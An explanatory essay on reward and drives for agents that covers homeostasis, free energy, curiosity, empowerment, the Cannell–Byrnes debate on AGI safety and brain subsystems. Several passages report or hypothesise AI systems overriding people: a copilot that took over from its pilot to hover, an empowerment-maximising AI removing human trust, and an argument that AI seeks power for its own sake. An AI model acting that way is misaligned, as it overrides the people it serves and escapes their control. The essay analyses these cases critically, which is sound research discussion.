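One way to make survival easier to learn is to reward an animal for keeping its body within safe limits, which biologists call homeostasis. Standard reinforcement learning usually gives a piece of food a fixed reward, but food is worth more to a hungry animal than to a full one. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin's homeostatic reinforcement learning therefore makes the reward depend on the state of the body.

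The theory assigns each important quantity, such as energy or temperature, an ideal level called a set point. The drive D measures how far the body is from its set points, and the reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

reward = D before − D after

Suppose an animal's energy has a set point of 100, and its drive is the squared gap between its energy and the set point, divided by 100. At an energy of 60, the gap is 40 and the drive is 16. Each mouthful adds 10 units of energy.

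| Mouthful | Energy | Drive | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 → 70 | 16 → 9 | 7 |
| Second | 70 → 80 | 9 → 4 | 5 |
| Third | 80 → 90 | 4 → 1 | 3 |
| Fourth | 90 → 100 | 1 → 0 | 1 |
| Fifth | 100 → 110 | 0 → 1 | −1 |

The same food becomes less rewarding with each mouthful, and the fifth is slightly unpleasant, so no separate rule is needed for when to stop eating.

If distant rewards count for less, an animal that maximises this reward also keeps its body near the set points. Add up the rewards with the usual discount γ, and most of the terms combine to give:

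total reward = D₀ − (1 − γ) × (D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

D₀ is the drive at the start, which the animal can't change, so it can increase the total only by keeping future drives low, especially those in the near future. Without the discount (γ = 1), the total would depend only on the first and last drive levels, and an animal that starved for a week before eating would do as well as one that ate immediately.

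Animals can apply these changing values to things they have already learned about. In a 2013 experiment, Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge taught rats that the appearance of a metal lever meant a squirt of extremely salty water in the mouth. The rats learned to avoid the lever. The experimenters then used drugs to make the rats short of salt. The next time the lever appeared, the rats rushed over and nibbled it, although they had never tasted salt while they needed it.

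A homeostatic agent is more than Cannell's survival agent with better feedback, because someone or something has to choose the quantities to regulate, their set points and how much each gap matters. In animals, evolution made these choices, and the result only approximates survival, which the body doesn't measure directly. For example, the human urge to breathe responds mainly to carbon dioxide, not to a lack of oxygen, so a person who walks into a room full of nitrogen can pass out without feeling short of breath.

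One set point isn't enough for interesting behavior, either. If the kitchen robot regulates only its battery, it will roll onto the charger and stay there. An animal has to leave its warm nest to find water, and leave the water to find food, because it can't satisfy all its drives in one place.

### Why not stay in a dark room?

Karl Friston, whose work on the brain's value systems came up earlier, has proposed a more general theory. A fish stays alive by remaining in water, within a certain range of temperatures, with enough oxygen. If we list all the conditions that fish are usually in, being on a riverbank is very improbable. Friston argues that living things persist by avoiding states that are improbable for their kind. The theory measures this improbability as surprise:

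surprise = −ln(probability of what the organism senses)

An organism usually can't calculate its surprise exactly, but it can calculate free energy, a related quantity that is never lower than the surprise. Reducing free energy therefore limits surprise. According to Friston's free-energy principle, perception, learning and action all reduce free energy, and the organism doesn't need a separate reward function. It can revise its expectations to fit the world or act to make the world match them.

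Critics objected that if animals want to avoid surprise, they should find a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing surprising will happen. Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark replied in a 2012 paper that surprise depends on what an animal expects. An animal that expects to eat, move around and meet others of its kind would find a dark room more and more surprising as it got hungry.

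That reply works, but it brings the drives back as expectations. Suppose an animal expects to be well fed 99% of the time. Being well fed then has a surprise of 0.01, and being hungry has one of 4.6. If the animal learned this expectation in the ordinary way, it would learn during a long famine that hunger is normal, and starving would no longer surprise it. To keep looking for food, it needs an expectation that evidence can't change. Such an expectation is very similar to an innate drive, or to the intrinsic cost that LeCun wanted to keep fixed. The mathematics can even be identical. If an animal expects its energy to follow a bell curve centered on 100 with a standard deviation of about 7, its surprise is the hunger drive in the table above plus a constant.

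An agent can also avoid surprise without fixed expectations. Glen Berseth and colleagues built agents that keep a running estimate of which situations are familiar from their own experience, and get more reward for more familiar ones. These agents learned to play Tetris without any reward for the score, because clearing lines keeps the board looking much the same. They also learned to dodge attacks in the video game Doom and to keep a simulated humanoid from falling over.

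All of these environments are unstable. Blocks keep falling, monsters keep shooting, and the humanoid falls if it does nothing. Staying in a familiar situation therefore takes a skill that people also happened to want. A kitchen is much more stable, so a robot with the same reward could roll into a cupboard, switch off its motors and earn more reward each hour until its battery ran out. To get it to wash plates, an engineer would have to add a reward for washing them, or at least some incentive to leave the cupboard.

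## Can one general drive replace many specific ones?

An engineer who wants the robot to leave its cupboard could add separate rewards for washing plates, exploring and recharging, or could look for one drive that produces most of this behavior. Researchers have proposed two main candidates, curiosity and empowerment. Curiosity rewards an agent for encountering things it can't yet predict. Empowerment rewards it for being in situations where its actions could lead to many different results. Neither drive refers to plates, food or smiles, so the same code could in principle run in any machine.

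### Rewarding surprise

The kitchen robot already measures how badly it predicts each camera image. To make it curious, an engineer can use that error as the reward. The error is the same surprise, −ln(probability), that organisms reduce in Friston's theory, but the robot now tries to increase it. At first this works well. The robot pushes a cup, fails to predict the fall, gets a reward and tries again. As its predictions improve, the reward shrinks and the robot moves on to something else.

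It won't move on from something it can never learn to predict. Suppose a faulty lamp comes on at random half the time when the robot presses the switch. However long the robot practises, the best it can do is give each outcome a probability of 50%, so every press brings a reward of 0.69. In the early 1990s the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a remedy, which is to reward learning progress instead of error:

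reward = prediction error before learning − prediction error after learning

Here are both rewards for a robot that starts by giving the cup's fall a probability of 50%, and raises this to 90% and then 99%:

| Experience | Error on cup | Progress on cup | Error on lamp | Progress on lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | – | 0.69 | – |
| Some | 0.11 | about 0.6 | 0.69 | 0 |
| A lot | 0.01 | about 0.1 | 0.69 | 0 |

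If the robot is rewarded for prediction error, it eventually spends all its time at the lamp switch. When progress is rewarded instead, the robot gets nothing from the lamp and less and less from the cup, so it looks for something it is still getting better at predicting. Progress is harder to measure than error because the robot has to compare its old and new predictions on the same events, and a lucky run can look like improvement.

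Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tested the simpler version, with prediction error as the only reward. They trained agents in 54 simulated environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two-player Pong, two physics simulations and two 3D mazes. The agents never received the game score, which the researchers used only to check how well the agents played.

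They also removed the signal that marks the end of a game. With that signal, a reward of 1 for every step alive is enough to produce high scores in some games, such as Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. The researchers wanted to test curiosity without this help, so for their agents death was "just another transition". The agents learned to avoid it anyway, because dying sent them back to the start of the game, which they had seen so often that they could predict it. In Breakout, each hit also left a more complicated pattern of bricks, so a curious agent scored points as a by-product of looking for surprises.

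The curious agents outscored random button-pressing in 70 to 75% of the Atari games, depending on how the agents processed the images. In some games they came close to agents trained on the score, and in Super Mario Bros. they got through several levels. But in a few games they did worse than random play.

This is impressive for an agent that isn't rewarded for its score, although random play is a low bar. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works in these games because their designers lead players from one new thing to the next. The agents that learned Tetris by seeking familiar situations support this explanation, because they had almost the opposite drive and also played well. If both drives can produce good play, the scores may reflect the design of the games more than the merits of either drive. A kitchen, unlike these games, isn't designed so that a robot finds something new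 whenever it does something useful.

Curiosity also turned out to be less generic than its formula suggests, because what the agents found surprising depended partly on which features the experimenters chose. Agents that had to predict raw pixels did badly in every environment. They did well when a second network reduced each image to a short list of features and they predicted those instead. One version of this network learned to work out which action the agent had taken between two images, so it kept the parts of the scene that the agent controlled and ignored much of the rest.

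That filter can remove some kinds of noise, such as leaves moving in the wind, but not noise that the agent causes. Burda and colleagues put a television in one of the mazes and let the agent control it. They found that an agent that causes the randomness itself can keep earning reward without making progress. The picture depends on what the agent does, so it passes the filter, but the agent can't predict it.

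### Counting what an agent could do

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, they object that designers have to invent and adjust a new utility function for each case, and they propose a single measure for any agent that can sense and act. They thought very different creatures try to keep their options open. For example, a bacterium with plenty of sugar lives longer and can reach more places, and a person with money has more choices. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car, which has more empowerment with a full tank than with an empty one.

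The definition uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much one thing tells you about another. The empowerment of a situation s over n steps is:

E(s) = the largest possible value of I(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ ; s′)

Here a₁ to aₙ are the agent's next n actions, s′ is the state that follows them, and I is the mutual information between the action sequence and that state. The maximum is over all probability distributions on action sequences, so empowerment depends on what the agent could do rather than what it actually does.

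If actions have certain results, the formula reduces to counting. Suppose the kitchen floor is a grid, and at each step the robot can stay where it is or move one cell north, south, east or west. If it can reach N different cells in two steps, its empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of N:

| Robot's situation | Cells it can reach in two steps | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 13 | 3.70 bits |
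| Corner | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| Open floor, with charge for one more move | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| Dead | 1 | 0 bits |

The 25 two-step sequences lead to only 13 different cells. If the robot chose among the sequences with equal probability, its actions would carry only 3.54 bits, because it would return to its starting cell too often. It reaches 3.70 bits by choosing sequences so that all 13 cells are equally likely.

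Noise lowers empowerment. Suppose a robot can only move left or right, and its motor reverses the command 10% of the time. Its empowerment over one step falls from 1 bit to 0.53. In a room where the floor carries the robot to a random cell whatever it does, its empowerment is zero. So an agent rewarded for empowerment would avoid the noise that traps an agent rewarded for prediction error.

Empowerment also solves part of the problem with survival as a goal. Unlike a reward for each step alive, empowerment drops before the battery is flat, so the robot gets a warning while it can still act. But a robot that looks two steps ahead gets the warning only when it has one move left, which is too late if the charger is ten cells away. To look 20 steps ahead, it would have to consider 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, action sequences. On a grid it could count the cells it can reach instead, but in a real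 kitchen that shortcut isn't available, so engineers have to use approximations.

The choice of what to measure matters too. Abel and colleagues restate the original definition in terms of the agent's next observation, while *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (Lucas and Precup, 2026) uses the next state of the world. Cannell points out that an agent rewarded for influence over its own observations might get that reward by staying in front of a mirror, where every movement changes what it sees. He therefore prefers to measure influence on the world, as the agent's world model represents it.

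### Cannell's case for empowerment

In 2022, Cannell argued that empowerment explains most human motives. Evolution selects for leaving descendants, but he estimated that reproduction comes roughly 100 billion brain cycles after birth, assuming about 100 cycles a second, the pace of the brain's fast rhythms. No brain can search that far ahead, so it needs a nearer target, such as empowerment, that helps with almost any distant goal.

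Cannell applied an argument like Omohundro's to wealth, health, knowledge and influence, and concluded that evolution made pursuing such things the main human drive. On this view, survival needs no drive of its own, because a dead agent has no empowerment. The drive for social status follows because much of what a person can achieve depends on other people. Curiosity follows because a new learner has to explore to learn what its actions do before it can tell which situations give it control.

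Cannell listed simulated agents that behave sensibly when driven by approximations of empowerment. They move to the centers of mazes, use keys, escape predators and learn to run and hop. He allowed exceptions, mainly sexual attraction, since an animal that cared only about empowerment would never mate. The others were love, empathy and altruism, which align a person with family and allies.

### Byrnes's objections

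Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AGI, disagreed with much of this in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*. He showed Cannell a draft and printed his replies alongside the text. Three of the exchanges bear on whether one drive could replace many:

| Byrnes's objection | Cannell's reply |
|---|---|
| Infants can't realistically work out which actions will lead to empowerment. | Infants' brains learn by prediction, and choose actions for the information and the options they bring. |
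| People have many innate drives, such as fear of heights, which together approximate an empowerment drive. Calling them an approximation explains little about any of them. | Some of the supposed drives aren't innate. Status-seeking, and probably fun, grow out of the general drive in early life. |
| Approximations come apart in new conditions. A powerful AI that maximised human empowerment might remove people's wish for friendship if something else gave them more power. | Any successful AI will rely on empowerment for the long term, because specific values are too hard to optimise far ahead. A model of people's short-term values, and a limit on changing people, would protect friendship. |

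In a later exchange, Byrnes illustrated the first objection with a set of lock picks. Pocketing them in the morning might increase your options in a city, but on a remote mountain they are just extra weight. You can judge whether to take them only if you know where you will be that afternoon, and a newborn doesn't have that kind of knowledge. His other example was newborn bats, which flap their arms constantly. Newborn humans don't, although flapping is equally useless to both at that age, so he concluded that bats must have a built-in urge to flap.

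Cannell answered that an animal needs only an estimate based on what it knows so far. He thought an agent that sought control of a bat's body would end up flapping, because a bat's long arms are suited to flapping. He also thought human babies flail their short arms because they are seeking control of their own bodies.

Cannell is right that an estimate is enough, but the grid example shows why a beginner's estimate has to be short-sighted, since the number of possibilities multiplies with every step. Looking a few steps ahead could well teach a baby to control its arms. It is much less likely to make a young animal practise for something it will do months later, and Byrnes thought play-fighting was practice of this kind. Cannell described a game of chase between his dog and cat, in which the cat tried to escape because it had learned that losing left it pinned to the floor with no options.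 Byrnes accepted that this could explain how the cat played once a game had started, but he asked why the two animals didn't ignore each other, and why animals that have never seen a real fight play-fight at all. Specific rewards can produce such practice. Singh and colleagues found that the best reward function made an agent open boxes long before they contained any food.

Byrnes gave anger as another example of a motive that brings power without any calculation about power. People may avoid crossing someone with a quick temper, which gives that person more influence. But the person doesn't lose their temper to gain influence and may never notice the effect.

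### When an approximation meets a powerful optimiser

The third objection is to Cannell's proposal to build AI that empowers people, so that it wouldn't need a detailed model of their values. Byrnes replied that people want power for the sake of other things, such as friendship, beauty and fun. They must eventually give up some of their options to get these things, and an AI that maximised only their options would have reason to stop them. He imagined a system of automated contracts that coordinates people better than trust does. The AI might install this system and then delete people's capacity for trust, since they would no longer need it.

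This problem has already occurred on a small scale. In 2020 Yuqing Du and colleagues built an AI copilot that helped people land a simulated spacecraft on the Moon, partly by keeping the pilot's empowerment high. When they gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, because a craft in the air can still reach more places than one that has landed.

Cannell replied that the copilot did not plan far enough ahead. A hovering craft eventually runs out of fuel and crashes, which leaves the pilot with no options, so a copilot that planned further ahead would land. He had a similar answer to Byrnes's worry about options that nobody may ever use. Designers could tell an AI to maximise people's empowerment in 2048, and its goal would then not cover what people did with that empowerment in 2049. Byrnes agreed that this version avoids that problem. But each answer makes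 the plan more plausible by adding to what designers must specify. They have to choose the date, write the model of short-term values and decide how much an AI may change a person before it has stopped helping that person.

### Is the wish for status innate?

Social status is a good test of the dispute because both men agree that people seek it and that it usually brings power. They disagree about how the wish arises. Byrnes distinguished three ways that people could come to do something that increases their empowerment:

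| Origin of the behavior | Byrnes's example | What it would mean for status |
|---|---|---|
| An innate drive | Breathing | People want status before they have learned what it is good for |
| Learning from their own experience | Checking the weather forecast before going out | Children find that influence over others gets them things |
| Reasoning, or learning from others | Avoiding prison without ever having been there | People see that those with high status get their way |

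Byrnes thought status-seeking was largely innate. Cannell at first mostly agreed that the genome contains something that makes people want status, because empowerment is too complex for a brain to compute. But in his replies to the essay he wrote that the drive isn't truly innate, and later that people learn almost all of it from experience. In his account, a baby tries to control whatever has large effects on its situation, including its limbs and its parents' beliefs. The baby observes neither directly, and a general learning signal can't distinguish between them. So the baby learns to move its arms, and the child later learns to influence what people think of it, through the same process.

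Byrnes's main evidence was heritability. He was fairly sure that how much people care about status depends on their genes, and hardly at all on which family within a country they grew up in. He saw no reason why some people would want status so much more than others if they wanted it only because it is useful. Cannell replied that genes could act indirectly, for example by making one child more curious and another more interested in control. This reply seems to answer the argument. Twin studies find that reading ability is substantially heritable, even though people have been reading for only about 5,000 years, far too short to have evolved a drive for it.

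Motives that serve no purpose may be more informative. Byrnes noted that people feel envy and anger toward fictional characters, who can't affect them. Many people also want to be remembered after they die, when their empowerment will be zero. An innate drive easily explains these motives, but a learned one might too. The kitchen robot kept going to the doorway for a while after an engineer deleted the reward that made the doorway valuable. Someone who has found admiration useful for decades might likewise want it even when it has no use.

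The best evidence for an innate drive would be a child or animal that sought status before it could learn what status is useful for. Hens form pecking orders, so some concern with rank doesn't require the cultural learning that Cannell describes. However, a hen might have learned only which birds to avoid. Byrnes admitted that he knew of no part of the hypothalamus or brainstem, the old regions beneath the cortex, where stimulation makes people feel high-status. The evidence he and Cannell exchanged doesn't settle the question.

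### Control and openness

Abel and colleagues recently found a limit on empowerment. They define an agent's plasticity as how much its observations influence its actions, so an agent that always does the same thing has none. They treat an agent and its environment as two parties exchanging signals, and prove that the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment, and vice versa. If Alice and Bob play poker, for example, Alice's influence on Bob's actions is both her empowerment and his plasticity.

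They also prove that an agent can't have the maximum of both over the same period. For a period of length T, with |A| possible actions and |O| possible observations at each step:

empowerment + plasticity ≤ the smaller of T × log₂|A| and T × log₂|O|

Suppose the kitchen robot has five moves and eight possible observations, and T is 10. Then the sum can't exceed 23.2 bits. If the robot's observations account for 20 bits of its actions, its actions can account for at most 3.2 bits of its observations. Here empowerment means the influence a particular agent actually has, whereas in the grid example it measured what the robot could have done. An agent far below the limit can increase both quantities, and any agent can alternate between learning and using what it has learned.

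In preliminary work, Lucas and Precup built agents that maximise plasticity alone. In their smallest test world, with two states and two actions, the agent ended up with about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no empowerment. In a larger one, it could choose between a room where its moves worked normally and a room where every move took it to a random place, and it chose the random room. Unpredictable surroundings give an agent the most information to react to, so this resembles the curious agent's problem with the television.

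Children seem to avoid both extremes. Hadi, in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)*, reports a discussion in which the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik suggested that children seek gains in empowerment more than empowerment itself. They play with a toy full of knobs and levers until they have mastered it, then get bored. This resembles Schmidhuber's reward for learning progress, applied to control instead of prediction. An agent that sought gains in empowerment would leave the middle of an empty room once it had learned to move around there, while one that maximised empowerment itself might stay.

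Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that an ideal learner seeks empowerment even if its designers never ask for it. Their argument is purely theoretical. It concerns Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through every possible future. In simplified form, they show that:

variational empowerment = empowerment − gap between the agent's learned behavior and the best behavior

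Empowerment measures how much control an agent has over its future. Variational empowerment is an estimate of it that never exceeds the true value, and as the agent learns, the estimate rises to meet that value. "Universal AI Maximizes Variational Empowerment" concludes that the agent therefore maximises empowerment, and that an AI might seek power for its own sake as well as for the rewards it brings.

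The formula doesn't seem to support that conclusion. When the gap closes, the estimate equals the agent's empowerment in its current situation, but nothing in the formula moves the agent to a situation where it has more empowerment. Suppose the kitchen robot gets reward only for sitting in a corner. Once it has learned to sit there, its behavior is optimal and the gap is zero. It has 2.58 bits of empowerment in the corner, although it would have 3.70 on the open floor. An agent with some other reward may well seek power, but it would do so for the reason Omohundro gave, that power helps it achieve its goals.

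### Is a general drive a value system?

An empowerment drive is a value system in most of the senses that researchers use. It can serve as a reward function, and a planner can use it to rate possible futures. It ranks the open floor above the corner and the corner above death, so James would count it as one. Cannell could accept this with little change to his position, since in 2010 he had already allowed a single value for rating futures. Empowerment is a better candidate for that value than survival because it also distinguishes between situations in which the agent is alive.

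The formula fits on one line, but the designer still has to make several decisions that change what the agent pursues. One is how far ahead the agent looks. Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues built an assistant that tried to preserve another agent's choices in a simple grid world. When the assistant planned far enough ahead, it opened doors and moved out of the other agent's way. With a shorter horizon, it blocked the other agent from entering a tunnel because the tunnel offered few choices, even though it led to a large reward.

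Designers also have to decide whose empowerment the system should increase. Gopnik described a caregiver as someone who tries to increase another person's empowerment over many years. If she is right, altruism might need fewer new mechanisms than Cannell's list of exceptions implies, since a parent could apply the same measure to a child. Cannell said the real question about a powerful AI is whether it optimises for its own empowerment or ours. Two such AIs could share almost all their code and still have opposite goals, the kind of small but important difference James warned about.

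A general drive also leaves open what the agent should do with its options. A kitchen robot with a good empowerment drive would keep its battery charged, prop the doors open and perhaps clear away anything that blocked its arm, but it would have no reason to wash a plate unless dirty plates got in its way. Abel's theory has the same gap. According to Hadi, Abel said he didn't yet have a full account of how goals or rewards would fit into it. Cannell's own description of people includes sexual attraction, the instincts behind altruism, and curiosity, which he came to call a primary innate drive distinct from empowerment. Byrnes would write a much longer list, but even these few additions matter, because empowerment can explain why nearly everyone wants health and money but not why some people give their money away.

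## How much of the brain is learned and how much is built in?

Byrnes's longer list of drives is plausible only if human genes build enough machinery to produce them all. Psychologists and neuroscientists have argued for decades about how much of it genes build.

Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, compared the mind to "a crowded zoo" of evolved programs, each suited to one problem, such as recognising faces or choosing a mate. Steven Pinker popularised this view, called evolved modularity, in *How the Mind Works* (1997). In *The Birth of the Mind* (2004), Gary Marcus defended a milder version, in which genes produce a first draft of the brain's circuits and experience revises it.

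Cosmides concluded that people have an evolved program for catching cheats, and her best-known evidence came from a card puzzle. People see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and choose which to turn over to check a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". Most get it wrong, but most get it right when the cards show drinks and ages and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18. Cosmides found that people also did well on an invented rule, that a man who eats cassava root must have a tattoo, as long as the story made cassava a privilege. But her subjects had a lifetime's experience of permissions and of people who ignore them, so a general learner could probably have acquired the skill too.

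Cosmides and Tooby also argued that no general signal of success could teach an animal everything it needs, because a good meal and a good mate share nothing the animal could observe. Survival as the only reward had the same problem. But this argument supports having many drives, and a single learning algorithm could serve all of them.

Cannell took nearly the opposite view in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015), proposing that people learn all their significant mental algorithms, including those for language and faces. He defined a universal learning machine as one that starts with a learning algorithm, a utility function and a prior over possible internal programs. For the brain, he also allowed a rough initial layout and a small library of simple innate circuits. That is much more than the survival drive he had suggested in 2010, and he called the brain's learning and reward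 machinery "somewhat complicated".

Cannell argued that the human genome is too small to specify every connection in the brain. The genes of a worm with a few hundred neurons can specify each connection, but a human brain has about 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. Identifying one neuron among 100 billion takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits, so a list of where every connection goes would need about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters at 2 bits each, or 6.2 billion bits, so the list would be about 600,000 times too long. Genes must therefore build large regions by repeating simple patterns. Cannell saw no reason to think that the main visual area, with some 200 million neurons, needs more genetic instructions than a small region does.

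At 6.2 billion bits, the genome is too small to list the brain's connections one by one, but it could still contain many specific instructions. It could hold the text of several hundred books, and a small part of that capacity would be enough to specify a large variety of built-in mechanisms.

### Ferrets that saw with their auditory cortex

If one learning algorithm runs throughout the cortex, a region should be able to take over another region's job when it receives the other region's input. Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT tested this in newborn ferrets. The researchers removed some of the normal targets of the fibers from the eye, along with the usual input to the auditory pathway. The fibers then grew into the relay station for hearing, which passed visual signals to the auditory cortex. In 2000, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur reported that this auditory cortex had developed cells that respond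 to edges at particular angles, and that these cells formed a map like the one in visual cortex but less orderly.

Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur then asked whether the ferrets treated these signals as sight or as sound. They rewired only one hemisphere and taught the ferrets to go to one spout for a sound and another for a light. During training, they showed the light where its signal would reach the normal hemisphere. Then they showed it where its signal would reach only the rewired one. The ferrets went to the spout for light, although the signal had arrived in their auditory cortex. They could also distinguish striped patterns, but less sharply than with normal vision.

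Similarly, in people who lost their sight early, reading Braille activates regions that handle vision in sighted people. A woman who was blind from birth and read Braille fluently lost that ability after a stroke damaged these regions on both sides of her brain, although she could still feel the dots. Lore Thaler and colleagues scanned two blind men who find their way by making clicks and listening to the echoes, and the echoes activated their visual cortex. Cannell cited this study because echolocation requires precise timing between movement and hearing, and the men must have learned all of it.

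These results are strong evidence for a general cortex, but they don't tell us much about drives. The ferrets learned to choose a spout because they wanted what came out of it, and the researchers hadn't rewired that desire.

### What is in place before experience

Cannell acknowledged that anatomists find the same cortical regions doing the same jobs in nearly every brain, which seems to favor evolved modularity.

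Finding a skill in the same place in everyone's brain is weaker evidence that the skill is built in than it may seem. Literate people use roughly the same patch on the underside of the left hemisphere to recognise written words, yet evolution has had no time to produce a program for reading. Zeynep Saygin and colleagues scanned children at age five, before they could read, and again at eight. The connections each child had at five predicted where the response to words would appear at eight. So a skill can develop in the same place in everyone because that region already has suitable connections, without any built-in program for it.

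*My computational framework for the brain*, an older essay by Byrnes, describes two ways cortical regions differ from the start. Genes lay down a rough wiring diagram, for example linking the area that moves the toes to the area that receives sensation from them. They also give each region different settings for the same learning algorithm. If C has followed A and B twice, these settings affect whether the region predicts that it will follow them a third time. The best settings depend on how regular the signals are, and may well differ between vision and muscle control.

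Experiments with embryos confirm that much of this structure develops without experience. In mice, a protein released at the front of the growing cortex helps set where its regions form. Fukuchi-Shimogori and Grove (2001) reported that adding a second source of the protein at the back could produce a partial second copy of the region that maps the whiskers. Verhage and colleagues (2000) bred mice whose neurons couldn't release any chemical signals to each other. The mice's brains still formed normal layers, pathways and synapses before birth, though the neurons then began to die.

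Besides layers and pathways, some useful content also seems to be present early. Crair, Gillespie and Stryker kept kittens' eyes closed and found that an orderly map of edge-detecting cells still formed in the visual cortex. Without normal vision, the map began to deteriorate at about three weeks of age. The kittens' genes may have specified the map directly. Alternatively, the cortex may have learned it from waves of spontaneous activity that cross the retina before the eyes open, in which case the genes had arranged the training data.

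### Byrnes's two subsystems

Byrnes thinks each view is a good starting point for a different part of the brain. In *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, he recommends looking for powerful learning algorithms in the cortex and the structures that work with it, and for many small, specific mechanisms in the hypothalamus and brainstem. He develops the idea in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, which he revised in January 2026.

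Byrnes's Learning Subsystem takes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. He claims that it learns from scratch: its outputs are random at first, and might only make the animal twitch, but become useful through learning. In his view, its architecture and settings are innate, but it starts with no useful content. The kittens are hard to reconcile with this claim unless the waves in the retina count as training.

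The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem. Byrnes compares it to the part of a tax program that determines which form to attach for a company in Texas. It has a great many simple rules with little in common. One might make an animal get goosebumps when cold. Another might make an underfed animal feel hungry, find food more rewarding, become less fertile and feel less pain. Some rules produce behavior directly, while others send training signals, including reward, to the Learning Subsystem. In Byrnes's simplified example, a squirrel's cortex and a person's run similar algorithms, but the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and the person's rewards high status.

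He also compares how much of the brain's volume the telencephalon, which is most of the Learning Subsystem, takes up in different species. Its share is 87% in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 77% in certain parrots, 51% in chickens and 22% in frogs. The comparison suggests that flexible behavior needs a large learner, but it is weak evidence about how simple the drives are, because thousands of rules might fit into a small volume.

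The division resembles the old theory that people have a rational brain wrapped around a reptilian one, which neuroscientists have abandoned. Byrnes rejects that theory and thinks even the earliest vertebrates had both subsystems. He also disagrees with Jeff Hawkins, a neuroscience writer with a similar two-part picture. Hawkins says the neocortex's model of the world has no goals of its own, yet he says "we" are that model, trapped in a body that a brutish old brain largely controls. Byrnes objects that a model without goals wouldn't hope for a better future.

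Byrnes thinks all motivation comes ultimately from the Steering Subsystem. This changes how we should read Cannell's 2010 claim that learned beliefs in the cortex override the circuits for hunger and pain. When a dieter turns down cake, beliefs about health and appearance do affect the choice, but on Byrnes's account they do so by activating other drives, perhaps the wish for approval, that outweigh hunger.

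### Why a mouse needs two visual systems

A mouse's defense against birds of prey has to work the first time. In 2013, Melis Yilmaz and Markus Meister showed that laboratory mice that had never met a bird of prey usually freeze or run for shelter when a dark disc expands overhead.

Byrnes argues that genes can't connect a mouse's escape reflex to its visual cortex. The visual cortex finds patterns in whatever the eyes send it, and one of these might be a dark shape expanding high in the field of view. But which neurons will respond to that pattern depends on learning, so genes have no fixed place to attach the reflex. The mouse therefore has a second, cruder visual system in the superior colliculus, part of the brainstem, with a detector in a predictable place. This detector responds to any dark shape that expands in the right part of the view, whether or not it is a bird.

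The neuroscientist David Linden described such duplication as clumsy design in *The Accidental Mind*. Byrnes disagrees and says he would put both systems into an AGI. An animal also benefits from recognising things too specific for a detector to evolve, such as the smell of an individual tree, and only a learning system can do that. In fruit flies, smells similarly go both to a learning center called the mushroom body and to the lateral horn, which handles innate responses.

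### What the built-in part could contain

If an engineer were to build a Steering Subsystem for an AGI, it wouldn't have to match a human one. Byrnes sorts the possible ingredients into three classes:

| Class | Possible examples | Found in people? | Expected in AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed for general intelligence | Curiosity, attention to human speech and activity, signals that help to set up the learner | Yes | Yes |
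| Otherwise human | Social instincts, disgust, awe, hunger, pain, fear of spiders | Usually | Only if researchers work out how they function and developers choose to include them |
| Neither | A drive to increase a bank balance or invent a better solar cell | No | Yes, by default |

Byrnes isn't sure what belongs in the top row. He thinks an AGI needs innate curiosity early on, before it has learned from experience that information is useful. Later it could seek information because that helps with its other goals, and engineers might be able to turn off the innate drive. He doubts that undirected curiosity is enough, since a curious AGI could spend forever finding deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds. Newborns' attention to faces and voices suggests that the human brainstem supplies some direction.

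He puts social instincts in the middle row because people with very unusual ones can still be highly intelligent. His main example is high-functioning sociopaths, some of whom he has known well. They understood language, science and other people, and could carry out elaborate plans. They could also answer questions about honor and justice correctly, but had no wish to act on the answers.

The example of sociopaths supports Cannell's view that many human drives are optional for intelligence, but it doesn't show how many a learner could lack at once. A learner might manage without any one drive and still fail without several. Byrnes says that sociopaths have some social instincts, since they would rather manipulate people than toys, and they also have hunger, pain and curiosity.

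Byrnes expects developers to use drives from the bottom row because they are easy to write and at first give developers what they want, but he thinks these drives would become dangerous in a capable AGI.

### Counting kinds of neuron

If the hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of separate mechanisms, they might need many kinds of cell. Biologists can now check by measuring which genes are active in each of millions of cells and grouping cells with similar gene activity into types. In 2023, several teams used this method to publish atlases of the whole mouse brain, with thousands of cell types.

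Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, a preprint that has not been through peer review, argue that the atlases fit Byrnes's division. The cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, but the greatest variety is in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. Across the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum, the same types recur with modest local variation, whereas most small clusters of cells in the brainstem and hypothalamus have distinctive types of their own. Chen and Macosko describe the difference with a power law:

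number of types = c × Nᵏ

Here N is the number of neurons in a region, and c and k are constants for each subsystem. Chen and Macosko report that the exponent k is below 1 for the learning regions and above 1 for the steering regions. With illustrative exponents of 0.2 and 1.1, a region with ten times as many neurons would have about 1.6 times as many cell types at the lower exponent and about 12.6 times as many at the higher one. They compare the growth of the learning regions to adding more weights to an artificial network without changing the code that defines it.

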